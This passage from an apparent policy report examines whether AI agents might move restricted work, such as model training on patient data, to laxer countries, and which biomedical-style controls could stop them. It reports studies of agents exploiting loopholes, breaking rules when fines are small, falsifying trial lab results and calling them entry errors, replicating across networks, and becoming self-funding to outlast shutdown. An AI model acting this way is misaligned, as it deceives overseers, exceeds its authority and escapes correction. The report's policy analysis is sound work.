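The safeguards that Liu and colleagues tested would do little to stop a user who wanted such strategies. Models often refused direct requests for loopholes, but almost never refused requests simply to get the best result under the rules. When asked to review its own loopholes, the trained model recognised only 37% of them as exploitative. An agent would therefore be unlikely to refuse a user who asked for the cheapest permitted way to train a model.

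An agent could also follow the wrong country's law by mistake. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that an AI system must work out which country's law applies before it can follow that law, and suggests using location data, user information and contracts. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) finds that chatbots infer the country partly from the language of the question, and can get it wrong in an otherwise fluent answer. An agent that made this error could do restricted work without knowing it is restricted, much as researchers do in unintentional ethics dumping.

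### Setting up and operating without people

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write that to keep itself running without anyone's help, an agent would need to act without supervision, earn enough to cover its costs, survive the loss of any one computer, and adapt when conditions change. They arrange these abilities in four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What could still stop it |
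|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and money that a person provides | The person ends the process or cancels the accounts |
| 2. Self-funding | Earn at least as much as it spends on computing, tools, fees and failed attempts | The company hosting it shuts it down |
| 3. Replicating | Start new copies faster than others can remove them | Its source of income disappears or platforms change their rules |
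| 4. Self-sovereign | Also revise its own strategies and code | No single company or authority |

Qu and colleagues argue that most of the components of a fully self-sovereign agent already exist, but acknowledge that nobody has yet combined them. Agents can hold cryptocurrency without a bank account, some computing services accept it, and a platform called RentaHuman lets agents hire people for physical tasks. Existing agents with their own digital wallets mostly depend on income from issuing novelty cryptocurrencies, which one platform could end by changing its policy.

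Earning a steady income is one of the main obstacles. In the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, a leading agent completed only 2.5% of them to a professional standard. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the figure is probably out of date. But Qu and colleagues note a lack of tests that measure both what agents earn and what they cost to run, even though an agent can complete many jobs and still lose money. Small errors also build up over long tasks, and an agent that revises its own methods may damage skills it already had.

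One developer reported that an agent had written more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate, even with no expenses, the agent would need more than 40 years to earn $450,000, the cost in 2022 of training a model as capable as GPT-3. A self-funding agent is therefore far more likely to run or adapt an existing model than to train a large one.

However, an agent needs much less than self-sovereignty to move restricted work abroad. An agent at the lowest level could rent foreign computers with its user's account and payment card. The higher levels matter mainly for enforcement, because they could leave a regulator with no user to fine and no single account to close. Manfred, the agent said to have formed its own company, does not seem to have reached that point.

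An agent that has the computers can already do much of the work. Qu and colleagues cite Anthropic's agents, which wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) with little human guidance. The incidents behind the EU's inquiries also showed that agents can operate on other organisations' computers without permission. But an agent would need people in the host country to carry out experiments on patients or animals.

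### Observed and predicted uses in sanctions evasion

People who evade sanctions hide who owns a company and route payments through third countries, and an operator moving restricted work might want to do the same. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, examines how North Korea and Iran use AI to evade sanctions. It distinguishes AI-assisted evasion, in which people use AI for particular tasks, from AI-enabled evasion, in which AI runs the whole scheme.

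In the documented cases, AI has assisted people. North Koreans who secretly work for foreign companies as remote IT staff have used AI to invent online identities and write job applications. They have also used live deepfakes, which replace a person's face on video, to disguise themselves in interviews. The schemes have still depended on people in the target country. One American went to prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at 309 companies.

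Arnold mostly forecasts what autonomous agents could do in future, such as manage networks of shell companies, move money between them and adapt when investigators get close. Arnold writes in the study's summary that countries seeking banned weapons "are beginning to use" AI to probe the systems that screen for sanctions evasion, but describes this only as feasible in the detailed discussion. Arnold did the research between June and November 2025, so some of these predictions may have come true since.

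If AI agents set up shell companies, investigators will lose some of their best clues, which are the mistakes people make in all the paperwork. United Nations investigators once found errors in a ship's registration that led them to evasion networks they had not known about. An agent that kept every form consistent would leave fewer such errors. Arresting an organiser would also achieve less if the software kept running or someone else could start a copy.

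In all the documented cases, people had already decided to evade sanctions and used AI to help, so these cases don't show what an agent would do on its own initiative.

### Breaking rules to reach a goal

Several experiments test whether agents break rules when doing so would help them succeed. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as purchasing assistants for a company that wanted low prices. Each model had to recommend a supplier of printer toner, and its instructions mentioned a state environmental regulation. The cheapest supplier with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, while the cheapest without one charged $2,800 and delivered faster.

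The researchers varied the wording of the regulation and what the agent knew about enforcement. In the small-fine condition, an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, exactly what the company would save by breaking the rule. The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified supplier.

| Model | Rule requires certification, no fine mentioned | Same rule, small fine | Prompt says only that a regulation exists, no fine mentioned |
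|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

Ten of the 12 models always complied with a clear requirement when the prompt did not mention a fine. Mentioning a small fine made seven models less likely to comply, apparently because some began to treat the fine as a price. Psychologists and economists have seen the same effect in people. When daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late.

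In the invented example of a company deciding whether to move abroad, an agent caused trouble by ignoring the penalty. In the study by Okamoto and colleagues, some agents considered the penalty but broke the rule because the penalty was too small. Telling an agent that a foreign regulator rarely inspects might have a similar effect, although the study did not vary the country.

Across all the wordings and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. These totals understate how often the models followed the rules, because in a third of the conditions the prompt said that certification was not mandatory, so choosing the cheap supplier broke no rule. Each result in the table comes from at most 25 attempts, so differences of a few points mean little.

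Pressure from a user had a larger effect. No model complied more than 9% of the time when the fine was small, an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, and the model was told only that a regulation existed. Adding an instruction to follow all laws, whatever the user asked, brought only one model back to 100% compliance. But agents mentioned the regulation in 96% of 6,743 non-compliant answers, so someone reading the answers could have spotted most of the violations.

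*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 scenarios in which agents were given longer tasks on a simulated computer. Nineteen concern health care, drugs or clinical trials. In one, an agent recruits patients for a trial that needs 50 eligible people a day to avoid cancellation, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. One model changed the laboratory results of the other 25 and described the original results as data entry errors.

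Across the 12 models, the share of runs in which a model broke ethical, legal or safety constraints ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had 80 runs, to 62.8% for xAI's Grok 4.20. Each scenario had two versions, one that demanded a result and one that only described the reward for achieving it. Models broke constraints in about 34% of runs when the prompt demanded the result and 29% when it did not, so most of this misconduct did not depend on a direct order.

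When Li and colleagues asked each model to judge its own violations, seven of the 11 models that had committed any called at least 82% of them unethical. Newer models were not reliably better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke constraints in 21% of runs, compared with 6% for the older GPT-5.1. Agents preparing a journal article manipulated data in 67% of runs, but agents doing almost the same analysis for a grant renewal did so in under 5%. AI models judged all the runs without human checks, and the scenarios deliberately contained loopholes, so these rates do not predict how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

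Agents may also break the law when they have little to gain from it. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, all now old, ordinary office requests that an agent could carry out lawfully or in breach of EU law, for example on data protection or copyright. The models acted lawfully in only 38% to 55% of the trials counted. The researchers discarded trials in which a model did not use the necessary tool, which left only about 30% of the trials in one category. Giving one model the text of the relevant law and telling it to comply made little difference.

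These experiments mostly concern rule-breaking, but moving work abroad may not break any rule. An agent that never falsified a record might still send a training run to a country that allows it, and might see this as the way to obey the law. Claude Opus 4.7's clean record therefore does not show that it would keep restricted work at home. The loophole experiments of Liu and colleagues are more relevant because their model searched for strategies that the rules allowed.

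### Whether agents choose lax jurisdictions

In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few experiments in which the law differs by country. They had two models play 10,000 people with backgrounds typical of four unnamed countries, and offered each person a chance to commit a crime. Theft and assault were illegal everywhere, but the sex trade was legal in two of the countries, and both models chose to take part in it more often there. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the rates were 1.9% and 4.6% where it was legal, and 1.5% and 0.1% where it was not.

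This is weak evidence that the law affected the models' choices. The simulated people also differed in income, religion and other characteristics, and the researchers did not tell them what the law was. The models were imitating people, sometimes badly. Meta's Llama 3.3 had 41% of the simulated people in one country commit assault, compared with an official rate of 0.03%. A separate test in a single country is more informative because only the expected punishment changed. Crime rose sharply when Qwen2.5's characters learned that offenders rarely got into trouble, and fell as the expected punishment became more severe.

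None of these experiments let an agent choose which country to work in. The incidents described so far, including Manfred's company and the escapes from test environments, also did not involve an agent choosing a host country for its weak rules without being told to. This report therefore has no documented example of the behaviour that would worry regulators most. Such a case could easily go unnoticed, because the agent would appear to have chosen the country for its low prices.

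Researchers could test for this behaviour fairly easily by giving an agent an ordinary task and a choice between equally priced data centres in two countries, only one of which restricts the work. If the agent chose the lax country more often than it did when neither country had the restriction, the restriction must have influenced its choice. Researchers could then raise the price in the lax country to measure how much more the agent would spend to avoid the restriction.

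## Which biomedical controls could work for AI

Developers and users already move restricted work abroad, so governments have reason to act before anyone has tested how AI agents choose a jurisdiction. Four questions help show which biomedical controls governments could borrow. What does the operator, whether a person or a company, still need from the home country? Can anyone there detect a breach abroad? Who can refuse something the operator needs? Does the refusal come before the harm?

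The table applies these questions to the controls with the clearest record in biomedicine, and gives the nearest measure for AI.

| Biomedical control | What the actor still needs | How a breach comes to light | Who refuses, and when | Nearest AI measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Approval to sell | Application papers, a few inspections | Drug regulator, after the trial | Copyright duty in the EU's AI Act (in force); condition on health data (proposed) |
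| Research funding | A grant | Review of the research plan | Funder, usually before the work | Data conditions on EU grants (proposed) |
| Journal rules | Publication | Public trial registers | Editors, after the trial | None that companies depend on |
| Israel's insurance rule | Payment for surgery | Papers the patient submits | Insurer, and patients know in advance | Customer checks by suppliers (partly in force) |
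| Host-country approval | Local patients and hospitals | Local inspectors | Host regulator, before the trial | Malaysia's order not to serve blacklisted firms (in force) |
| Lawsuits in the sponsor's country | Assets or business there | Victims' evidence | Court, often years later | Ordinary liability law (in force) |

Funders and journal editors have influence over university researchers because grants and publications matter to them. They have little influence over the largest AI developers, which raise their own money and can release a model without a journal's approval. But a developer still has to buy computing power and usually wants to sell the result, so its suppliers and the regulators in the markets where it sells are better placed to intervene.

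### Conditions on selling in Europe

When a regulator disregards a foreign drug trial, the company loses evidence it needs for approval. A trained AI model still works if a regulator rejects its training data, so a regulator that objects to how a developer gathered the data would have to refuse the product itself.

Van Kolfschooten and colleagues propose that the EU allow a medical AI system onto its market only if the developer collected data ethically throughout the project, wherever the collection took place. Companies that sell diagnostic tools to European hospitals need that market, so they would have good reason to comply.

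A breach would be harder to detect than in a drug trial, which leaves behind patients, hospital files and usually a register entry. A copied dataset may leave no trail. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires only a summary of a device's safety and clinical performance, so regulators do not automatically see the full training data. Refusal would also come too late to protect the patients, because the developer would already have their records. The EU could reduce both problems by requiring developers to register data collection before it starts, as it does for recent foreign drug trials.

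The AI Act already sets one condition of this kind. It requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy that respects owners who have reserved their work from data mining. Under Recital 106, in the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the model was trained, so that no provider gains an advantage in Europe by following weaker copyright standards elsewhere. Stability AI avoided a British ruling on its training because Getty could not show that the training took place in Britain, but a company in the same position would still need a copyright policy to offer its model in the EU.

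The duty is limited because a recital guides the interpretation of a law but does not create obligations by itself, and the Act requires a policy, not proof that every copy was lawful. Still, EU legislators attached a condition to foreign training when European publishers and artists stood to lose from it, but no similar condition to protect patients in poorer countries whose records train medical AI.

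Van Kolfschooten and colleagues also suggest options that would not require a new condition on sales:

- **Funding:** The EU could make its existing guidelines on trustworthy AI and on generative AI in research a condition of its grants. This could start quickly and would apply before anyone collected data, but only to projects that take EU money.
- **Benefit-sharing:** Under the Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement on plant, animal and microbial genetic resources, users obtain consent in advance and agree to share the benefits. Developers could do the same for health data.
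- **Tiered consent:** Patients could choose from a list of permitted uses for their data, as the African Academy of Sciences recommends.
- **A treaty:** States could agree on binding rules for collecting data, though van Kolfschooten and colleagues consider global consensus a distant prospect.

Unlike a ban on unethical data collection, benefit-sharing would address the complaint that communities provide data and get nothing back. But the benefit has to be useful locally. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues point out that access to an algorithm is worth little to a clinic that lacks the equipment to run it. When Van Kolfschooten and colleagues wrote, states negotiating a similar system for data on disease-causing organisms had failed to agree on one.

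The main objection to this plan, raised by its own proponents, is that rules written in Brussels could make "Western-style" norms the standard for everyone. Critics already make this objection to the OECD and UNESCO AI principles, which they say ignore African views on privacy. The objection is more political than legal, because the EU's Court of Justice has upheld EU rules that set conditions on conduct abroad, in cases on aviation emissions and animal welfare.

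The objection is strongest if the EU prescribes one form of consent. A rule that recognised only individual consent, for example, would not meet the San leaders' demand that researchers also approach the community. The EU could instead borrow from its timber rules and exclude data that developers gathered in breach of the law where the patients live. That would help enforce Kenya's law for patients there, but it would not protect patients in a country without a data protection law. Some minimum European standard would probably still be necessary, and African governments and patients would have a fair claim to help write it.

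### Checks by suppliers

A developer that doesn't want European customers can ignore all these conditions, but it still needs computers. American banks must verify their customers' identities, and several proposals would extend that duty to companies that rent out computing power.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, partly to prevent the misuse of large AI models. The requirement would also cover foreign resellers of American cloud services, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, reports that the proposal had not become law by March 2025. Even if it had, it would not have covered an independent Malaysian data centre.

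Other American rules ask suppliers to look further:

- **January 2025:** Cloud providers that might be helping a customer break export law should ask whether the customer intends to export the trained model, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025). The government later stopped enforcing the newer parts of this rule that depended on a chip's destination. Greenberg Traurig notes that older controls on companies with headquarters in China continued to apply.
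- **September 2025:** Exporters had to treat a company as blacklisted if blacklisted firms owned at least half of it. Morgan Lewis (2025) explains that the rule aimed to stop companies from escaping through reorganisation or artificially diluted shareholdings. An exporter could break it unknowingly, although knowledge affected the penalty. That November the government suspended the rule for a year during a trade truce with China.
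- **November 2026:** The rule on remote access to chips goes further than the earlier ones because it concerns a data centre's customers as well as its owners.

Supplier checks can stop restricted work early, because a data centre can refuse a customer before training begins. They are weaker at detecting such work, because the operator can see how many chips a customer uses and who pays, but not necessarily what the customer is computing. The operator also has a commercial reason not to ask, as the hard-drive case in Malaysia showed.

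Companies that provide AI models over the internet can often see more, since every request passes through their systems. Some already restrict customers by ownership. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it would not serve companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by firms based in countries where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. This is Anthropic's own policy, and a rival could decide not to copy it.

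Payment firms know who holds a card, but they can't tell from a cloud computing bill whether the work is restricted. They could help investigators trace an operator more easily than they could block restricted work in advance. An operator who pays in cryptocurrency may avoid these firms altogether.

None of these checks covers models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model without its developer and remove its safeguards. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that someone has already published a version of one of OpenAI's downloadable models with most of its restrictions removed.

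Such a model might even spread without buying computing power. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a freely available model copied itself to every machine on an eight-machine network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the test measured copying more than hacking. An agent running on stolen computers would have no supplier that could refuse it service. Customer checks therefore suit the training of large models much better than the use of small ones that already exist.

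### Registering agents

Checking a customer's identity is harder when the customer is an AI agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who lets an agent speed up their home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one approved the connection.

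Arbel and colleagues want the law to establish two kinds of identity for AI. "Thin" identity would connect each action to a person who can answer for it. "Thick" identity would pick out an agent with stable goals, so that a penalty affects whatever caused the harm. They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company run by AI and owned by identifiable people. An action would count as the company's only if it carried a digital certificate, which anyone could check against a public registry within a fraction of a second, much as web browsers already verify websites.

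The registry could also list limits on an agent's authority, such as a spending cap, an expiry date and the markets in which it may operate. A legislature could use the market limits to keep agents from buying certain services in certain countries. A data centre that checked the registry would then refuse a prohibited order before starting work.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough companies would register voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials beforehand. Some agents will lie about their identity, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues therefore want to require agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and to require businesses to verify the agents or share liability for the harm. A milder version would cover only risky fields such as finance and health care.

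Blycha and colleagues propose a similar scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). An agent would be registered to a legally responsible person or company from its creation, and software would check each important action against the agent's recorded authority before allowing it. They compare this to registering companies, vehicles and ships. Ships are an awkward example because owners can choose a lenient registry such as Panama's. Registering agents would probably identify more operators, but it would not stop countries from competing to offer the easiest registry.

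Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise each other's registrations only if they meet minimum standards. Without that condition, a certificate from the most permissive registry would be valid everywhere. Registration also does not guarantee that the owner can pay for harm. A plan by the law professor Kevin Werbach, which Blycha and colleagues discuss, addresses this by requiring a financial bond for the highest tier of registration.

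Governments have tried only small parts of this. The AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems to register them in an EU database, but Blycha and colleagues point out that the database does not control what a system does and probably omits most agents. Estonia is testing identity codes for AI. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that an American standards body began a project on agent identity in 2026. The full schemes remain proposals. Nooriam, the company that develops the protocols behind AULA, stands to gain if governments adopt it.

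The schemes would also miss unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues accept that registration reduces harm only in proportion to the share of agents it covers. An operator with something to hide could run a downloaded model on its own machines and deal only with businesses that do not check for registration.

### Designing agents to obey the law

Registration helps authorities find someone after an agent breaks a rule, but designing the agent differently might prevent the breach. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes agents that refuse illegal orders and do not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones, unlike "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt their users. The purchasing agents that complied less often once they learned of a small fine behaved much like henchmen.

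The proposal builds on existing law. A human employee cannot excuse a crime by saying that the boss ordered it, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that O'Keefe et al. want to apply this principle to AI.

Legislators could enforce a requirement that AI agents obey the law in several ways. They could require agents to pass a test before anyone uses them, much as a company must show that a drug is safe before selling it. Courts could let people cancel contracts that a lawbreaking agent had induced them to sign. AI chips could be designed to block uncertified agents, and government agents could refuse to deal with them. Testing agents before use would put the check before the work starts, as ethics committee review does in medicine, but this would help only if the test predicts what the agent does later.

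The proposal for law-following agents is only partly suited to restricted work abroad. O'Keefe et al. are most confident in it for agents that exercise government power, and are uncertain what the law should require of private agents. They also think it matters more that agents follow the central parts of criminal, constitutional and injury law than specialised rules. A licence requirement for training large models could easily count as specialised, so a law-following agent might not have to obey it.

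O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, record further doubts from lawyers and computer scientists. Agents that automatically obey the law could follow rarely enforced rules more strictly than legislators intended. Tests of legal reasoning depend on the jurisdiction, so an agent that passes an American test may still misread Malaysian law. Some participants feared that giving agents legal duties would distract from their developers' duties.

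Developers have started instructing their models to comply with applicable laws, as OpenAI does in its published specification, but *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* concludes that current systems are not generally designed to comply with the law. Customers may not demand legal compliance. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could credibly make them safe, and notes that the prediction has not come true.

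Liability could give companies a reason to build or buy law-following agents, and insurers might then require them, much as Israeli insurers refused to pay for illegal transplants. But the workshop's participants noted that insurers do not seem to have improved computer security much. AI agents would also be harder to assess than transplants, because an insurer would have to judge millions of actions with little past data, rather than one operation from the patient's papers.

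### One agent in three countries

Suppose a person in Munich directs an agent to train a diagnostic tool on patient records. The agent runs on rented computers in Malaysia, and a Honduran company owns it and signs its contracts. The user, the agent's location and its contracts therefore point to different countries' laws.

More than one country's law would apply, each to a different part of the arrangement:

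- **Malaysia** regulates what happens in the data centre, and its officials can order the operator to stop serving the customer.
- **Germany and the EU** can regulate the person in Munich. If that person runs a business there, EU data protection law probably covers the records, and the AI Act applies if the business uses the tool professionally or sells it in Europe.
- **Honduras** normally determines whether the company exists, who controls it and who may sign for it.

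The Honduran company might protect its owner less than expected. In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a Swiss company run from Germany as a German partnership, and partners are generally liable for a partnership's debts. A German court could treat a Honduran company run by a person in Munich the same way.

A cautious agent would obey every law that applies, which usually means following the strictest. This fails when one country requires what another forbids. For example, Malaysia might order the agent to hand over records that EU law bars it from disclosing. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that EU, American and Chinese AI rules already conflict in ways that no company can fully reconcile. An agent in this position should stop and ask its user, who should ask a lawyer.

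The problem is harder when the laws do not conflict. Suppose Germany required a licence to train such a tool, but only on German territory, and Malaysia required none. The agent could train it in Malaysia without a licence and still obey every applicable law. Law-following design can therefore prevent evasion, but it does not prevent regulatory arbitrage and could even encourage it.

O'Keefe et al. list ten open questions for their proposal, and none is about which country's law an agent should follow. When the law is unclear, they consider having an agent predict how a court would rule. In this case, the answer might depend on whether the agent imagined a court in Munich or in Kuala Lumpur.

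German legislators could close the gap by applying the licence rule to anyone in Germany who directs training abroad. International law allows this because the person gives the orders from Munich. Alternatively, developers could build agents that apply the user's home rules everywhere for a short list of dangerous activities. That would be simpler for the agent, but a private company would choose the list. In either case, German officials would still need help from Malaysia or a supplier to stop training already under way.

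### International agreements

Common rules would leave fewer gaps for an agent to find. The only binding international treaty on AI and human rights is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which negotiators finalised in March 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and non-members can also join the treaty.

The convention binds only states that ratify it, not companies or agents directly. Those states must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, but they have more freedom in how they deal with other private companies. The convention mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore do little to stop a developer from running risky experiments abroad. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues describe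 its requirements as not very stringent and doubt that many states will ratify it.

Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

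The compact does not bind anyone yet, and G20 agreements are normally political promises without legal force. The G20 includes the United States, China, the EU and Brazil, so the compact could involve most of the governments that matter for training the largest models. But Malaysia, Singapore and Honduras are not members, and in the Munich case only Germany would have taken part in the agreement.

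The compact could still gain force indirectly, as the Declaration of Helsinki did. For example, governments could refuse to buy AI from companies that don't allow independent checks, or cloud providers could require customers to report serious incidents.
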